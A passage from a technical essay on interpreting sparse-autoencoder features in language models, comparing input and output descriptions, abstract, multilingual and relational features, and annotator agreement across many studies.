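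They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and in the last third the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

Two of their examples show the contrast. A layer-8 feature that is active on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it had little effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it at the right strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

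The input score measures whether a feature responds to the same tokens that its decoder direction promotes, not whether it responds to a particular token. A feature active only on "Dallas" that promoted only "Texas" would meet the definition of an input-token feature perfectly but have an input score of zero. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion that most features have only one meaningful side.

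The list $\ell$ is also a poor guide to what early features do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Input to Output* that in shallow layers the list often repeats the tokens that activate the feature, and that it comes closer to the real effect only in deeper layers. For example, the list for the "primary" feature consists of forms of "primary", but the feature's effect is to produce "school". So an early-layer feature with a clear effect can have a near-zero output score because its list is wrong.

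The few features with high scores on both sides behave in a similar way. One in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list, and increasing its activation made the model repeat "lenses". Another, for "long", produced "term". Both promote a common next word for their trigger, so a feature can score high on both sides and still promote a different word from the one that activates it.

Arad and colleagues mainly wanted to find good features for steering. An earlier benchmark, AxBench, had found that sparse-autoencoder features steer poorly compared with simpler methods. When Arad and colleagues removed features with output scores below 0.1 on Gemma-2 9B, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but they calculate it by comparing their filtered results with the benchmark's published numbers.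 Compared with their own unfiltered results, the score rose by a factor of about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Prompting the model scored higher, at about 1.07.

Later results on steering are mixed. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token worked better than choosing them by output score in all three models compared. Liu and colleagues tried the output-score filter on the smaller Gemma-2 2B and found no benefit over using every feature. Their model, judge and rule for choosing the steering strength all differed from the original setup, and they don't treat their result as a refutation. These results concern the usefulness of the output score and don't contradict the observation that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what steering with it will do.

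### How often the two sides mean the same thing

Liu and colleagues studied most directly how the two sides relate. They took 50 features from each of five Gemma-2 2B layers, ranging from the first to near the last, and had a language-model agent describe both sides of each feature. The agent could run new tests and revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds.

An input description passed if the feature activated on at least 80 percent of the prompts written to fit it and stayed inactive on at least 80 percent of closely related prompts that did not fit. For the output description, the agent increased the feature's activation in contexts where it was already active and recorded which token scores rose and which fell. The tokens covered by the description had to account for at least half of the total rise, after a penalty for covering tokens whose scores fell. Both descriptions passed for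 215 of the 250 features.

Liu and colleagues then sorted these 215 pairs into three relations. In an Equivalent pair, both sides express the same core concept. In a Shift, they express different concepts with a supported connection between them. In a Break, both descriptions are reliable but nothing establishes a connection. A language model helped classify the pairs, and Liu and colleagues reviewed the results.

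Of the features, 63.7 percent were classed as Shift and about 7 percent as Break. Only about 29 percent were classed as Equivalent, with the same meaning on the input and output sides. One Equivalent feature, from layer 24, is active on construction materials and promotes masonry terms such as "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks". One Shift feature is active on trucks and promotes "load" and "freight", and another is active on text about eligibility for a programme and promotes "apply" and "file". A Break feature from layer 0 is active on "progress" and related forms but promotes British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

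The exact percentages depend on how the features were classified. The language model had to choose Break if it found no coherent connection, then Equivalent if the core meaning was the same, and otherwise Shift. Shift is therefore the default for any pair with some connection, and the line between Shift and Equivalent is a matter of judgement. For example, Liu and colleagues count a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes" as Shift, but someone else could reasonably call it Equivalent because both sides are about legislation. Two researchers who independently labelled 40 features sometimes chose different relations.

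The share of Break features may be too low. The agent had written an account of how the two sides were connected and revised it to get a high score from a language-model judge. The classifier received this account and its score before choosing a relation. Of the 215 features, 15 (7 percent) did not pass the judge's test for a supported connection. This matches the share of Break features, so the category may largely repeat the earlier test. An independent classifier given only the two descriptions could well find more breaks.

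As a rough check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar input and output descriptions for 41 percent of features, compared with the 29 percent that Liu and colleagues call Equivalent. But Gur-Arieh's group used a different definition and read the output side from the weights, a method that tends to repeat the input in early layers. In both studies, fewer than half of the features had the same meaning on both sides. Both used sparse autoencoders and included only features with good descriptions of each side, so the shares could differ for the transcoder features in attribution graphs.

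### Causes outside the nearby text

Even a careful description of the input side can suffer from the locality bias that Arora and colleagues criticize in *ADAG* (April 2026). To measure this bias, they picked 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They cut 1,000 web documents to 128 tokens each and searched them for the 20 passages that activated each neuron most. For each passage, they estimated each earlier token's contribution by multiplying the token's initial representation by the neuron's sensitivity to it.

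After the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens explained less and less of the activation. On the output side, a similar problem appeared in the early layers. Arora and colleagues found that the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position in the text more than half of the time.

An input-token feature could be defined by the token on which it is active or by the token that causes it to be active. These tokens are usually close together in the first layers. In later layers, a label based on nearby words can correctly describe where the feature is active but misidentify the cause, and the usual label scores might not reveal the mistake.

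The problem is not visible in the Dallas prompt because the prompt is only eight words long, so everything that could have activated a feature is close by. Researchers usually label the same feature using longer texts. However, Arora and colleagues measured neurons, and dictionary features may not depend on distant text to the same degree.

Describing the output side also seems to be harder for people. Arora and colleagues asked an expert to describe both sides of eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit, then measured how well a language model could predict the true values from each description. The average correlation was 0.779 for the input side and 0.648 for the output side. Descriptions by a language model scored 0.774 for the input side and 0.812 for the output side. Eight groups are weak evidence, but the result suggests that people who label features by hand may do worse on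 the output side even when they have the right data.

### What a forced choice loses

A scheme with exclusive categories makes annotators choose either the input or the output side of a feature. This loses little information when both sides mean the same thing. But Liu and colleagues classed roughly 71 percent of features as Shift or Break, and for these the chosen side doesn't determine the other. The business feature's category and label would cover only business competition if an annotator treated it as an input feature, and only war if the annotator treated it as an output feature. Either way, a later reader couldn't work out that the feature is about trade wars.

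A defender of exclusive categories can reply that only one side of a feature, its input or its output, usually matters on any one prompt. Birardi and Paulo argue similarly that a feature only needs a clear meaning within the family of prompts under study. The structure of attribution graphs strengthens this reply. Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs so that the arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold, and the arrows out of it show what it affects. The full graph therefore contains both sides whatever the feature is called, so the label "Dallas" doesn't need to mention Texas if that feature has an arrow to "Texas".

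This reply is convincing at the two ends of a graph but less so in the middle. A word in the prompt triggers an early feature, and a late feature changes the answer, so a reader can check either one directly. In the middle layers, neither the prompt nor the answer is enough to determine what a feature means. Both of Arad and colleagues' scores are low there, so they give an annotator no reason to prefer one side. The Dallas explanation needs a feature for Texas in these same layers.

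Inputs and effects on the output also both matter when grouping features on a single prompt. Arora and colleagues often saw neurons with similar inputs and opposing effects on the output. Grouping by input would put these neurons together, and their effects would partly cancel out in an intervention on the whole group. To avoid this, they group neurons only if both their inputs and their effects are similar. With 16 groups on prompts about state capitals, 0.1 percent of the pairs within groups had completely opposing effects, compared with 14.4 percent under a standard clustering method. Someone could also see this conflict from the arrows in a graph, but only by looking at each feature's arrows before merging the features.

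The reply doesn't apply when researchers use categories beyond a single prompt. When they count the kinds of features in a whole dictionary, no prompt determines whether a feature's input or output side is relevant. The same is true when they choose a feature for steering by its label. For example, someone who steered with the "primary" feature would get the word "school" over and over.

An annotator could avoid most of this loss by recording both what activates a feature and what it promotes, then marking which of the two the explanation of a particular prompt relies on. The business feature's entry would read "active on business competition, promotes war". For feature 74108, the annotator would still have to decide whether it promotes the word "capital" or the name of a capital.

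## Abstract-concept features

Many features in the middle layers have no clear trigger in the prompt and no clear token that they promote. Researchers usually call these features abstract, but they use the word in three senses that don't always apply to the same features.

### Three meanings of "abstract"

A feature can count as abstract because it sits between the input features and the output features of an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues offer this only as an observation about where abstract features usually lie, but someone reading a graph can easily use it as a test. A feature can also count as abstract because it responds to the same meaning across a range of words, phrasings or languages. Or it can count as abstract by elimination, because it is neither an input feature nor an output feature. Ameisen and colleagues arrive at the category in this last way.

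The "Texas" features in the Dallas graph probably pass all three tests. They lie between "Dallas" and "say Austin", they are active although the prompt never mentions Texas, and no single token explains them. But it is easy to construct features that pass one test and fail another:

| Constructed feature | Place | Breadth | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A middle-layer feature that responds only to the word "Texas" and activates "say Austin" on the prompt "The capital of Texas is" | Passes | Fails | Fails: it is an input feature |
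| A first-layer feature that responds to "heart", "cœur" and "Herz" | Fails | Passes | Unclear: translations may count as closely related tokens |
| A feature that responds to "synergy", to Michael Jordan and to a few other unrelated things, and promotes no particular token | Varies with the prompt | Fails | Passes |

Place is the least stable of the three because a feature's place depends on the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", and they also activate other features that use 9 as an intermediate result. On the prompt "4 + 5 =", the push towards "9" would lead straight to the answer. The same features can therefore be one step from the output on one prompt and in the middle of the calculation on another.

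### What the other categories leave over

Birardi and Paulo describe their Semantic-Concept features in terms of breadth and call them typical of middle layers. But their rule for this category requires neither breadth nor a middle-layer location, and it accepts nearly every feature that the earlier rules leave unclassified.

Even the published example is open to another reading. Birardi and Paulo take a layer-4 feature to stand for the artist Edward Hopper, and its highest activation, 21.4, is on "Hopper". But the feature also reaches 10.1 on "paintings" and 7.5 on "painter" in a probe that doesn't mention him, "A person who creates paintings and artworks is called a painter". On "A famous painting is Nighthawks", it is more active on "painting" than on the title. A feature for painters and their work that responds most strongly to Hopper would fit these numbers at least as well. The rule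 can't distinguish the two readings, and neither can the pipeline's naming step, which uses the content word with the highest activation and would produce "Hopper" either way.

The informal proposal from May 2026 would split these remaining features into two categories. A feature for Hopper or for painting would probably be "cross" because a reader can find its pattern, while a feature that activates most strongly on unrelated content words would be "obscure". Birardi and Paulo's rule puts both kinds under Semantic-Concept.

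### Features shared across languages

The best evidence that some features are abstract in breadth comes from prompts in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. They had already identified these groups as multilingual, so the figure can't be generalized to other features. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Another 10 were active in every language but not influential enough to survive pruning in all of them, which again shows that a feature's breadth does not determine its place.

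The interventions are more convincing than the counts. The researchers suppressed the features for antonyms and turned on features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. In each language, the model then gave a synonym of "small" in that language. The synonym features needed six times their normal activation, which is unnaturally high, but the change took effect at about the same strength in all three languages, roughly four times normal. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, also taken from English, made the model give the opposite of "hot" in each language.

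To find out how common such features are, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their translations. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on two texts, their overlap is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 0 if the texts have no active features in common and 1 if the sets are identical. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

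Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a similar pattern in models they had trained themselves on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature $f$ by the entropy of its activity across the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language $l$. After rescaling, a feature active in only one language scores 0, and a feature equally active in all five languages scores 1. In 12-layer models, the average score rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output, whether English made up 90 or 20 percent of the training data. Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model from Meta, showed the same pattern. A 4-layer model did not, so the pattern may occur only in models with enough layers.

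Harrasse and colleagues also found exceptions to the link between a feature's breadth and its layer. The first layer sometimes already connected words with the same meaning in different languages, much as the constructed "heart" feature does. Circuits for predicting determiners (words such as "the") stayed largely specific to one language.

A high entropy score doesn't show that a feature stands for a concept, since a feature for commas could score close to 1. The layer averages also give more weight to features that are active more often, which could favour features like that one. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the most consistently shared features and reports several that respond to full stops and colons just before an answer. Another responds to "is", "ist" and "es", and to a colon in Chinese. These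 features are active across languages, but a short list of tokens describes them well. The paper inspected only features active just before the answer, where punctuation and "is" are common, so the
inspection can't establish what share of multilingual features are of this kind.

For less concrete subjects, the overlap in features between languages can be small. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, looked for slang features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire", and ranked features by how much more often they were active on the slang uses. Of the top 100 features for each language, English, Hebrew and Russian shared only 9 in layer 9 and 10 in layer 20. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists never shared more than 7 features, so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance. Steering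 with the shared features also changed how formal the model's writing was in six other languages, including Japanese and Amharic.

Still, about 84 percent of the features on the three lists appeared on only one of them. Some of these may be specific to particular words more than to a language, because the Hebrew and Russian lists are based on only 18 and 15 words. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) similarly found that toxicity features overlapped more for some language pairs than for others.

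Researchers also disagree about whether the shared features are English ones. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude 3.5 Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features, but with English as the default, because these features often have stronger direct connections to English outputs. Harrasse and colleagues trained one model on no English, and its features were still most multilingual in the middle layers. Shared features therefore don't depend on English, although a model trained mainly on English may still favour it.

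### Splitting and absorption

A feature's breadth also depends on the dictionary. As researchers train larger dictionaries for the same model, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for the names of US states, and a larger one has a separate feature for each name. An annotator would put the first under abstract concepts and the others under input tokens. The count of abstract features would fall although the model had not changed. Lindsey and colleagues point out that two different features may do the same job after a split, so the number of features that prompts share gives only a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

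Some broad concepts can't be a single feature at all, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as the set $C$ of all inputs to which it applies and write $D$ for all other inputs. In a sparse autoencoder that simply sets negative values to zero, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. One feature can therefore match the concept exactly only if

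$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

where $\mathrm{Conv}$ stands for the smallest region that contains all the points and has no dents or holes, and the bar adds the region's edge. If the activations for US states surrounded those for some other topic, no single feature could be active on all the states and nothing else. The theorem concerns what is possible, and training may fail to find a suitable feature even where one exists.

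Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A general feature stays in the dictionary but does not activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "US states" feature might activate on every state except Texas because a "Texas" feature already indicates that Texas is a state. Training can favour this arrangement because it rewards having few active features. An annotator who read the top examples for the general feature would reasonably label it "US states" and would not notice that Texas was missing.

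Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested how well general and specific features fit together. They worked with images, so their figures don't carry over directly to language models. They compared six types of sparse autoencoder, using 500,000 images to link general "parent" features to specific "children" and another 500,000 to evaluate the links. In a good hierarchy, the "tennis" feature should be active whenever "tennis racket" is, and usually at least as strongly. For a parent with activation $a_p$ and a child with activation $a_c$, they measured

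$$P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0) \quad \text{and} \quad P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$$

The first value falls when the parent feature stops activating, which they call hard absorption. The second falls when both features are active but the child weakens the parent, which they call soft absorption.

A standard autoencoder already had many sensible groupings. About a third of its features fitted into a hierarchy, and children of the same parent tended to be similar. But parents and children often had inconsistent activation strengths, and a parent was rarely active at the same time as any of its children. Most hierarchies had only two levels, except in an autoencoder trained under several nested limits on the number of active features, where about a third of the features in the hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. Another design imposed a hierarchy from the start, but most of its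 children were no more specific than their parents.

Some of these results depend on the method. Grandien and colleagues built most of the hierarchies by linking features that were active together, which guarantees a fairly high value for the first measure. They also scored features as more abstract when the images that activated them were less similar to each other. A feature that responded to a random mixture of images would therefore score as very abstract, even if it had no meaning.

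### Abstract or unexplained

For language-model features too, the label "abstract" may mean only that an annotator looked for a token and didn't find one. The same is true of any category reached by elimination. The search can also fail when a simple answer exists. For example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated supposedly dead features with a single token.

Zhang and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a feature follows a consistent pattern people have no word for. In their framework, the inputs that activate a feature already form a concept, and whether the feature looks like a jumble depends partly on the annotator's vocabulary. An annotator's failure to name a feature is therefore weak evidence about whether it follows a consistent pattern.

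A better test is whether the feature responds to new texts that express the same thing in different words, which can be checked even without a good name for the feature. The lookup-table feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 passes this test. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out the minute at which an observation ended. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. To predict the year, the model apparently adds the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, a result that follows from the arithmetic but could not have been predicted from a list of nearby tokens.

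Serbian makes it possible to check many features at once, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 sentences in the two scripts. The models split the two versions of each sentence into entirely different tokens, yet the average overlap between active features was 0.58 for the same sentence in both scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences and Gemma-3-27B. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, which differ in script, language and wording, had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The pattern held when Karne changed the size of the dictionary, so feature splitting had not removed the shared features.

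These results answer the strongest version of the objection, since a list of tokens can't easily explain features that respond to the same meaning in different scripts and words. But the results concern whole sets of features, and an annotator judges one feature at a time. So Karne also selected individual features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a subject. If the labels were right, these features should also have been active on the Serbian translation. They failed to activate on it up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and they failed on Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin text.

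The fourfold figure is an upper limit, because choosing features that were active in English and Russian gave those languages an advantage. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature active only on earlier tokens would count as inactive. The difference between the two Serbian scripts is harder to attribute to the method, because the sentences differed only in their letters and neither script was used to choose the features. A feature can thus be active for a meaning in both English and Russian but inactive for the same meaning in Serbian, and a reader could not tell this from its label.

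## Relational features

A feature can respond to the same meaning in several languages and still represent only a topic. To complete the Dallas prompt, a model has to apply the relation "capital of" to Texas, not just represent the topics of Texas and capitals. This kind of relation links a subject to an object, as "capital of" links Texas to Austin and France to Paris. The Equivalent, Shift and Break relations of Liu and colleagues instead link the two sides of a single feature.

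### A test for "capital of"

A relational feature should respond to a relation across different pairs, and not to other text about the same topic. For example, a feature for the relation between a place and its capital should be active on "the capital of Texas" and "Peru's capital", regardless of the place or wording. It should not be active on "Many capitals have a parliament building", which would activate a feature for the topic of capitals but doesn't connect any place to its capital.

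Changing the feature should also change which relation the model applies. Suppose a researcher takes the prompt "The capital of Texas is" and replaces the feature with one for "largest city of", without changing the representation of Texas. The answer should change from "Austin" to "Houston". If it changed to "Sacramento", the feature stood for the state. The same replacement should produce "Los Angeles" on a prompt about California, which would rule out a feature that only promotes "Houston". France wouldn't work for this test because Paris is both its capital and its largest city.

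### Diffuse activity

The probe-prompting pipeline requires neither property. Its rule for Relationship features only checks whether a feature's activity is spread evenly enough over the text, although Birardi and Paulo write that these features "appear to encode a relation or context rather than a named entity".

It is easy to construct features that this rule gets wrong. Imagine a feature that is active throughout legal prose, with an average activation of 70 percent of its peak. Its sparsity is 0.3, low enough for the Relationship category, although it doesn't relate anything to anything. Now imagine a feature that is active only on "of" in phrases such as "the capital of Texas" and "the capital of Peru", and whose replacement makes the model apply a different relation. In a text of $n$ tokens, its average activation is $1/n$ of its peak, so its sparsity is

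$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

or 0.9 for ten tokens. That is far too high for a Relationship feature. If it peaked on "of" in at least four out of five probes and on nothing else in the fifth, the pipeline would class it as Semantic-Dictionary, together with ordinary detectors of the word "of".

The published example of a Relationship feature looks more like a topic than a relation. Birardi and Paulo name it "(Capital) related". Its activation averages about 36 on "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and about 32 on "A state in the United States is Delaware", which doesn't mention capitals. On a longer sentence that defines a capital as the seat of government, the average is only about 19. In the sentence about Dover, the feature is least active on "of". Each average covers only a handful of tokens, but the results fit a feature for states and cities better than one for "capital of". The feature's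 name isn't evidence for either reading, because the pipeline names every Relationship feature after a content word, and so after a topic.

The pipeline's interventions can't settle the matter because all 44,596 of them swap one entity for another while keeping the relation fixed. For example, in questions about state capitals, Birardi and Paulo replace features for Indiana with features for Minnesota and check whether the answer changes from Indianapolis to Saint Paul.

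### Decoding a relation from its subject

Other researchers have looked for relations without using dictionaries of features. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a simple formula could replace the many layers of computation between a subject and its object. For each relation $r$, they used

$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

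where $s$ is the model's representation of the subject at a middle layer and $o$ is its final representation, just before it predicts the object. They estimated the matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ from eight examples, by calculating how small changes in $s$ affect $o$. The constant $\beta$ corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the effect. They then applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether it predicted the same next token as the full model.

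They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For 48 percent of the relations, the formula matched the model on most subjects. It failed almost completely on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time.

The successful formulas work across different pairs, as the test requires. But each one consists of a whole matrix, while a feature can only add a fixed direction to the activations. When Hernandez and colleagues instead added one fixed vector to the subject, the result matched the model much less often. A single feature therefore probably can't replace $W_r$, though it could still indicate which relation to apply. Their intervention doesn't test this, because it changes the subject and keeps the relation. For example, it edits the representation of Miles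 Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet" when asked what he plays.

Later work casts doubt on whether the matrices represent relations. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the decoder for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Their decoders for the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were roughly interchangeable, with an accuracy of about 0.65. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the decoder made for them. They conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

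Arithmetic fits this conclusion less well. The number 13 must give 19 under "plus 6" and 10 under "minus 3", so a decoder that extracted one property of 13 would fail. Christ and colleagues trained a compact model on some arithmetic relations, and it produced decoders for unseen relations with an average accuracy of 0.96. On a varied set of factual and linguistic relations, the same approach worked only for new relations very close to those in training.

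Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, attribute much of the success of linear decoding to the subject. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the linear formula matched the model 87.5 percent of the time for countries' capitals but only 7.5 percent for people's fathers. To explain the difference, they used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to estimate what the model was likely to write about each subject, then checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the relational question. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the linear formula's success, although the estimate used no information about the relation.

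Most of the exceptions relate to the number of possible answers. The formula did better than predicted for the gender of a name, which has only two possible answers, and worse for parents, which has hundreds. Some successes are also uninformative. When asked which university a person attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 out of 91 people, so a formula could match it without identifying any university. Even so, the correlation suggests that part of what looks like "capital of" is already in the representation of the country. In a dictionary, that part could belong to a feature labeled "France".

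### Changing the relation

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, come closest to the intervention the test requires. They gave models lists of example pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word. To find which attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) carried the task, they scrambled the pairs and then restored the usual output of one head at a time. In GPT-J, they took the ten heads that did most to bring back the right answer and added their average outputs for each task. They call the sum a function vector.

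Adding this vector to the activations made GPT-J perform the task on a new word without any examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, counting only words that the model answered correctly when given examples. The most telling test used the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with various words in place of x. GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4 percent of the time normally and 52.7 percent of the time with the antonym vector. The vector changed the relation applied to the same word, even though the prompt specified a synonym.

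Function vectors, though not dictionary features, show how a reader could mistake a relation for an output. The country-capital vector most promotes the tokens "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so an annotator would probably label it "say a capital". Todd and colleagues tested how much such a list captures by building new vectors that matched the originals only on their top 100 tokens. On capitals, the new vector reached 58.1 percent accuracy, compared with 83.2 percent for the original, so "say a capital" describes much of what the original does. On antonyms, it reached only 4.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent, so the most promoted words reveal little of what that vector does. Matching all of the roughly 50,000 tokens raised accuracy on antonyms to 39.6 percent, but an annotator sees only the top of such a list.

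Among dictionary features, the antonym features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are the strongest candidates for relational features. Replacing them with synonym features changed the relation from antonym to synonym but not the word it applied to. However, the evidence that they respond to antonyms in general comes from only two words, "small" and "hot".

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) provides broader but less direct evidence. The more of a relation's neurons the researchers switched off, the more facts involving that relation the model got wrong. Some neurons served several relations, including ones that were not closely related, and some worked across languages. Switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved the model's performance on others. These experiments show that the model's recall of the facts depends on these neurons.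 To show that the neurons determine which relation the model applies, a researcher would have to exchange one relation's neurons for another's.

### No relational category in Anthropic's scheme

Anthropic's scheme of input, abstract and output features has no category for relations, so relational features are split among the three. The antonym features count as abstract because neither a single trigger nor a single promoted token explains them. The imagined "of" feature would count as an input feature because it is active on only one token. A feature that worked like the country-capital vector would count as an output feature.

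The labels in a diagram can also leave the relation out. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that the words "plays" and "sport" activate groups of features they call "sport" and "say a sport". The first label names a topic and the second a type of answer. Suppressing the sport features made "basketball" much less likely and affected the Michael Jordan features less, so the answer depends on the sport features. But Jordan also played professional baseball for a time, and a feature that promoted sports in general would promote both answers. To find out whether any of these features represents "plays", a researcher would need to replace it with a feature for another relation, such as "briefly tried".

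### Relations between features

There may also be no feature to categorise. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that adding up features can't represent order. A duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck would have the same sum. One solution is for the model to transform one of the two representations before adding it:

$$z = x + Ay$$

Here $x$ and $y$ represent the two things, and the matrix $A$ marks the role of the second. If the original features have directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$, a sparse autoencoder trained on $z$ would probably find $2m$ features: the originals and their duplicates $Av_1, \dots, Av_m$, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo features".

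Suppose a model used $A$ to record which state a city is in. The dictionary would then have two features for each state, such as one for Texas itself and one for being in Texas. An annotator might label both of these "Texas" and consider one redundant. The relation "is in" would be the matrix that connects the two features in every pair, and nobody could see it by looking at one feature at a time.

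A model could also connect things by giving them matching identifiers, much as a database does. An identifier only has to differ from the others in the same text, so it could be effectively random and have no meaning that a label could capture. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural. They suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens' representations, which might reveal "relation features" that ordinary dictionaries miss.

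### What fixed attention leaves out

Attribution graphs are also limited because they hold attention fixed. According to earlier research summarised by Rohweder and colleagues, when a model recalls a fact, MLP layers first add many attributes to the subject's representation, and attention heads later extract the one needed to answer the question. If that is right, attention does much of the work of applying "capital of". But the features in these graphs replace only the MLPs, so what attention carries between tokens appears in the arrows rather than as features. The Michael Jordan graph, for instance, has direct arrows from his features to "basketball" that represent the work of attention heads alone.

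Attribution graphs don't show why a model attends to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Models usually solve such prompts by finding the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph for this prompt has arrows from "Sally" to "say Sally", but nothing in it represents "followed 'Aunt'", the relation used to select the answer.

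Fixed attention can also make a relational feature fail the test. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during interventions too, so a feature that changes the relation by redirecting attention would appear to leave it unchanged. Birardi and Paulo let attention change in their swaps but not in their graphs, and they suspect that this mismatch explains some of the failures.

Researchers have begun to trace attention as well. The score that determines how much one token attends to another depends on both tokens' representations. If the first has features with activations $a_i$ and directions $d_i$, and the second has activations $b_j$ and directions $d_j$, the part of the score that comes from features is

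$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, d_i^{\top} M d_j$$

where the matrix $M$ belongs to the attention head. Each term depends on a pair of features. With 100 active features on each token, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every two tokens, which makes the result hard to read. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through such interactions and add the explanations to attribution graphs.

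In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead divide the space in which an attention head compares tokens into a small number of interpretable parts. Some parts match tokens by semantic category, and others by which things belong together in the text. Wattenberg and Viégas, who also co-authored this paper, had feared that dictionaries would miss this second kind of link. Both methods describe how features on two tokens interact. A scheme that categorizes single features cannot record that a "capital" feature on one token and a "Texas" feature on another together direct the model's attention.

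## Measuring agreement between annotators

Two careful annotators can put the same feature in different categories. For example, one may think it stands for the relation "capital of" and the other for the topic of capitals. If this happens often, the number of features in each category depends on who did the sorting. To measure how often annotators disagree, researchers have two people sort the same features independently and compare the results.

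### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, $p_o$, is the share of features that both annotators put in the same category. It can be high even when they agree on little that matters. Suppose two annotators decide which of 100 features are output-promoting:

| | B: output-promoting | B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: output-promoting | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: not | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

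The two annotators agree on 92 of 100 features, but neither considers 90 of these output-promoting. At least one annotator considers the other ten features output-promoting, and both agree on only two of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

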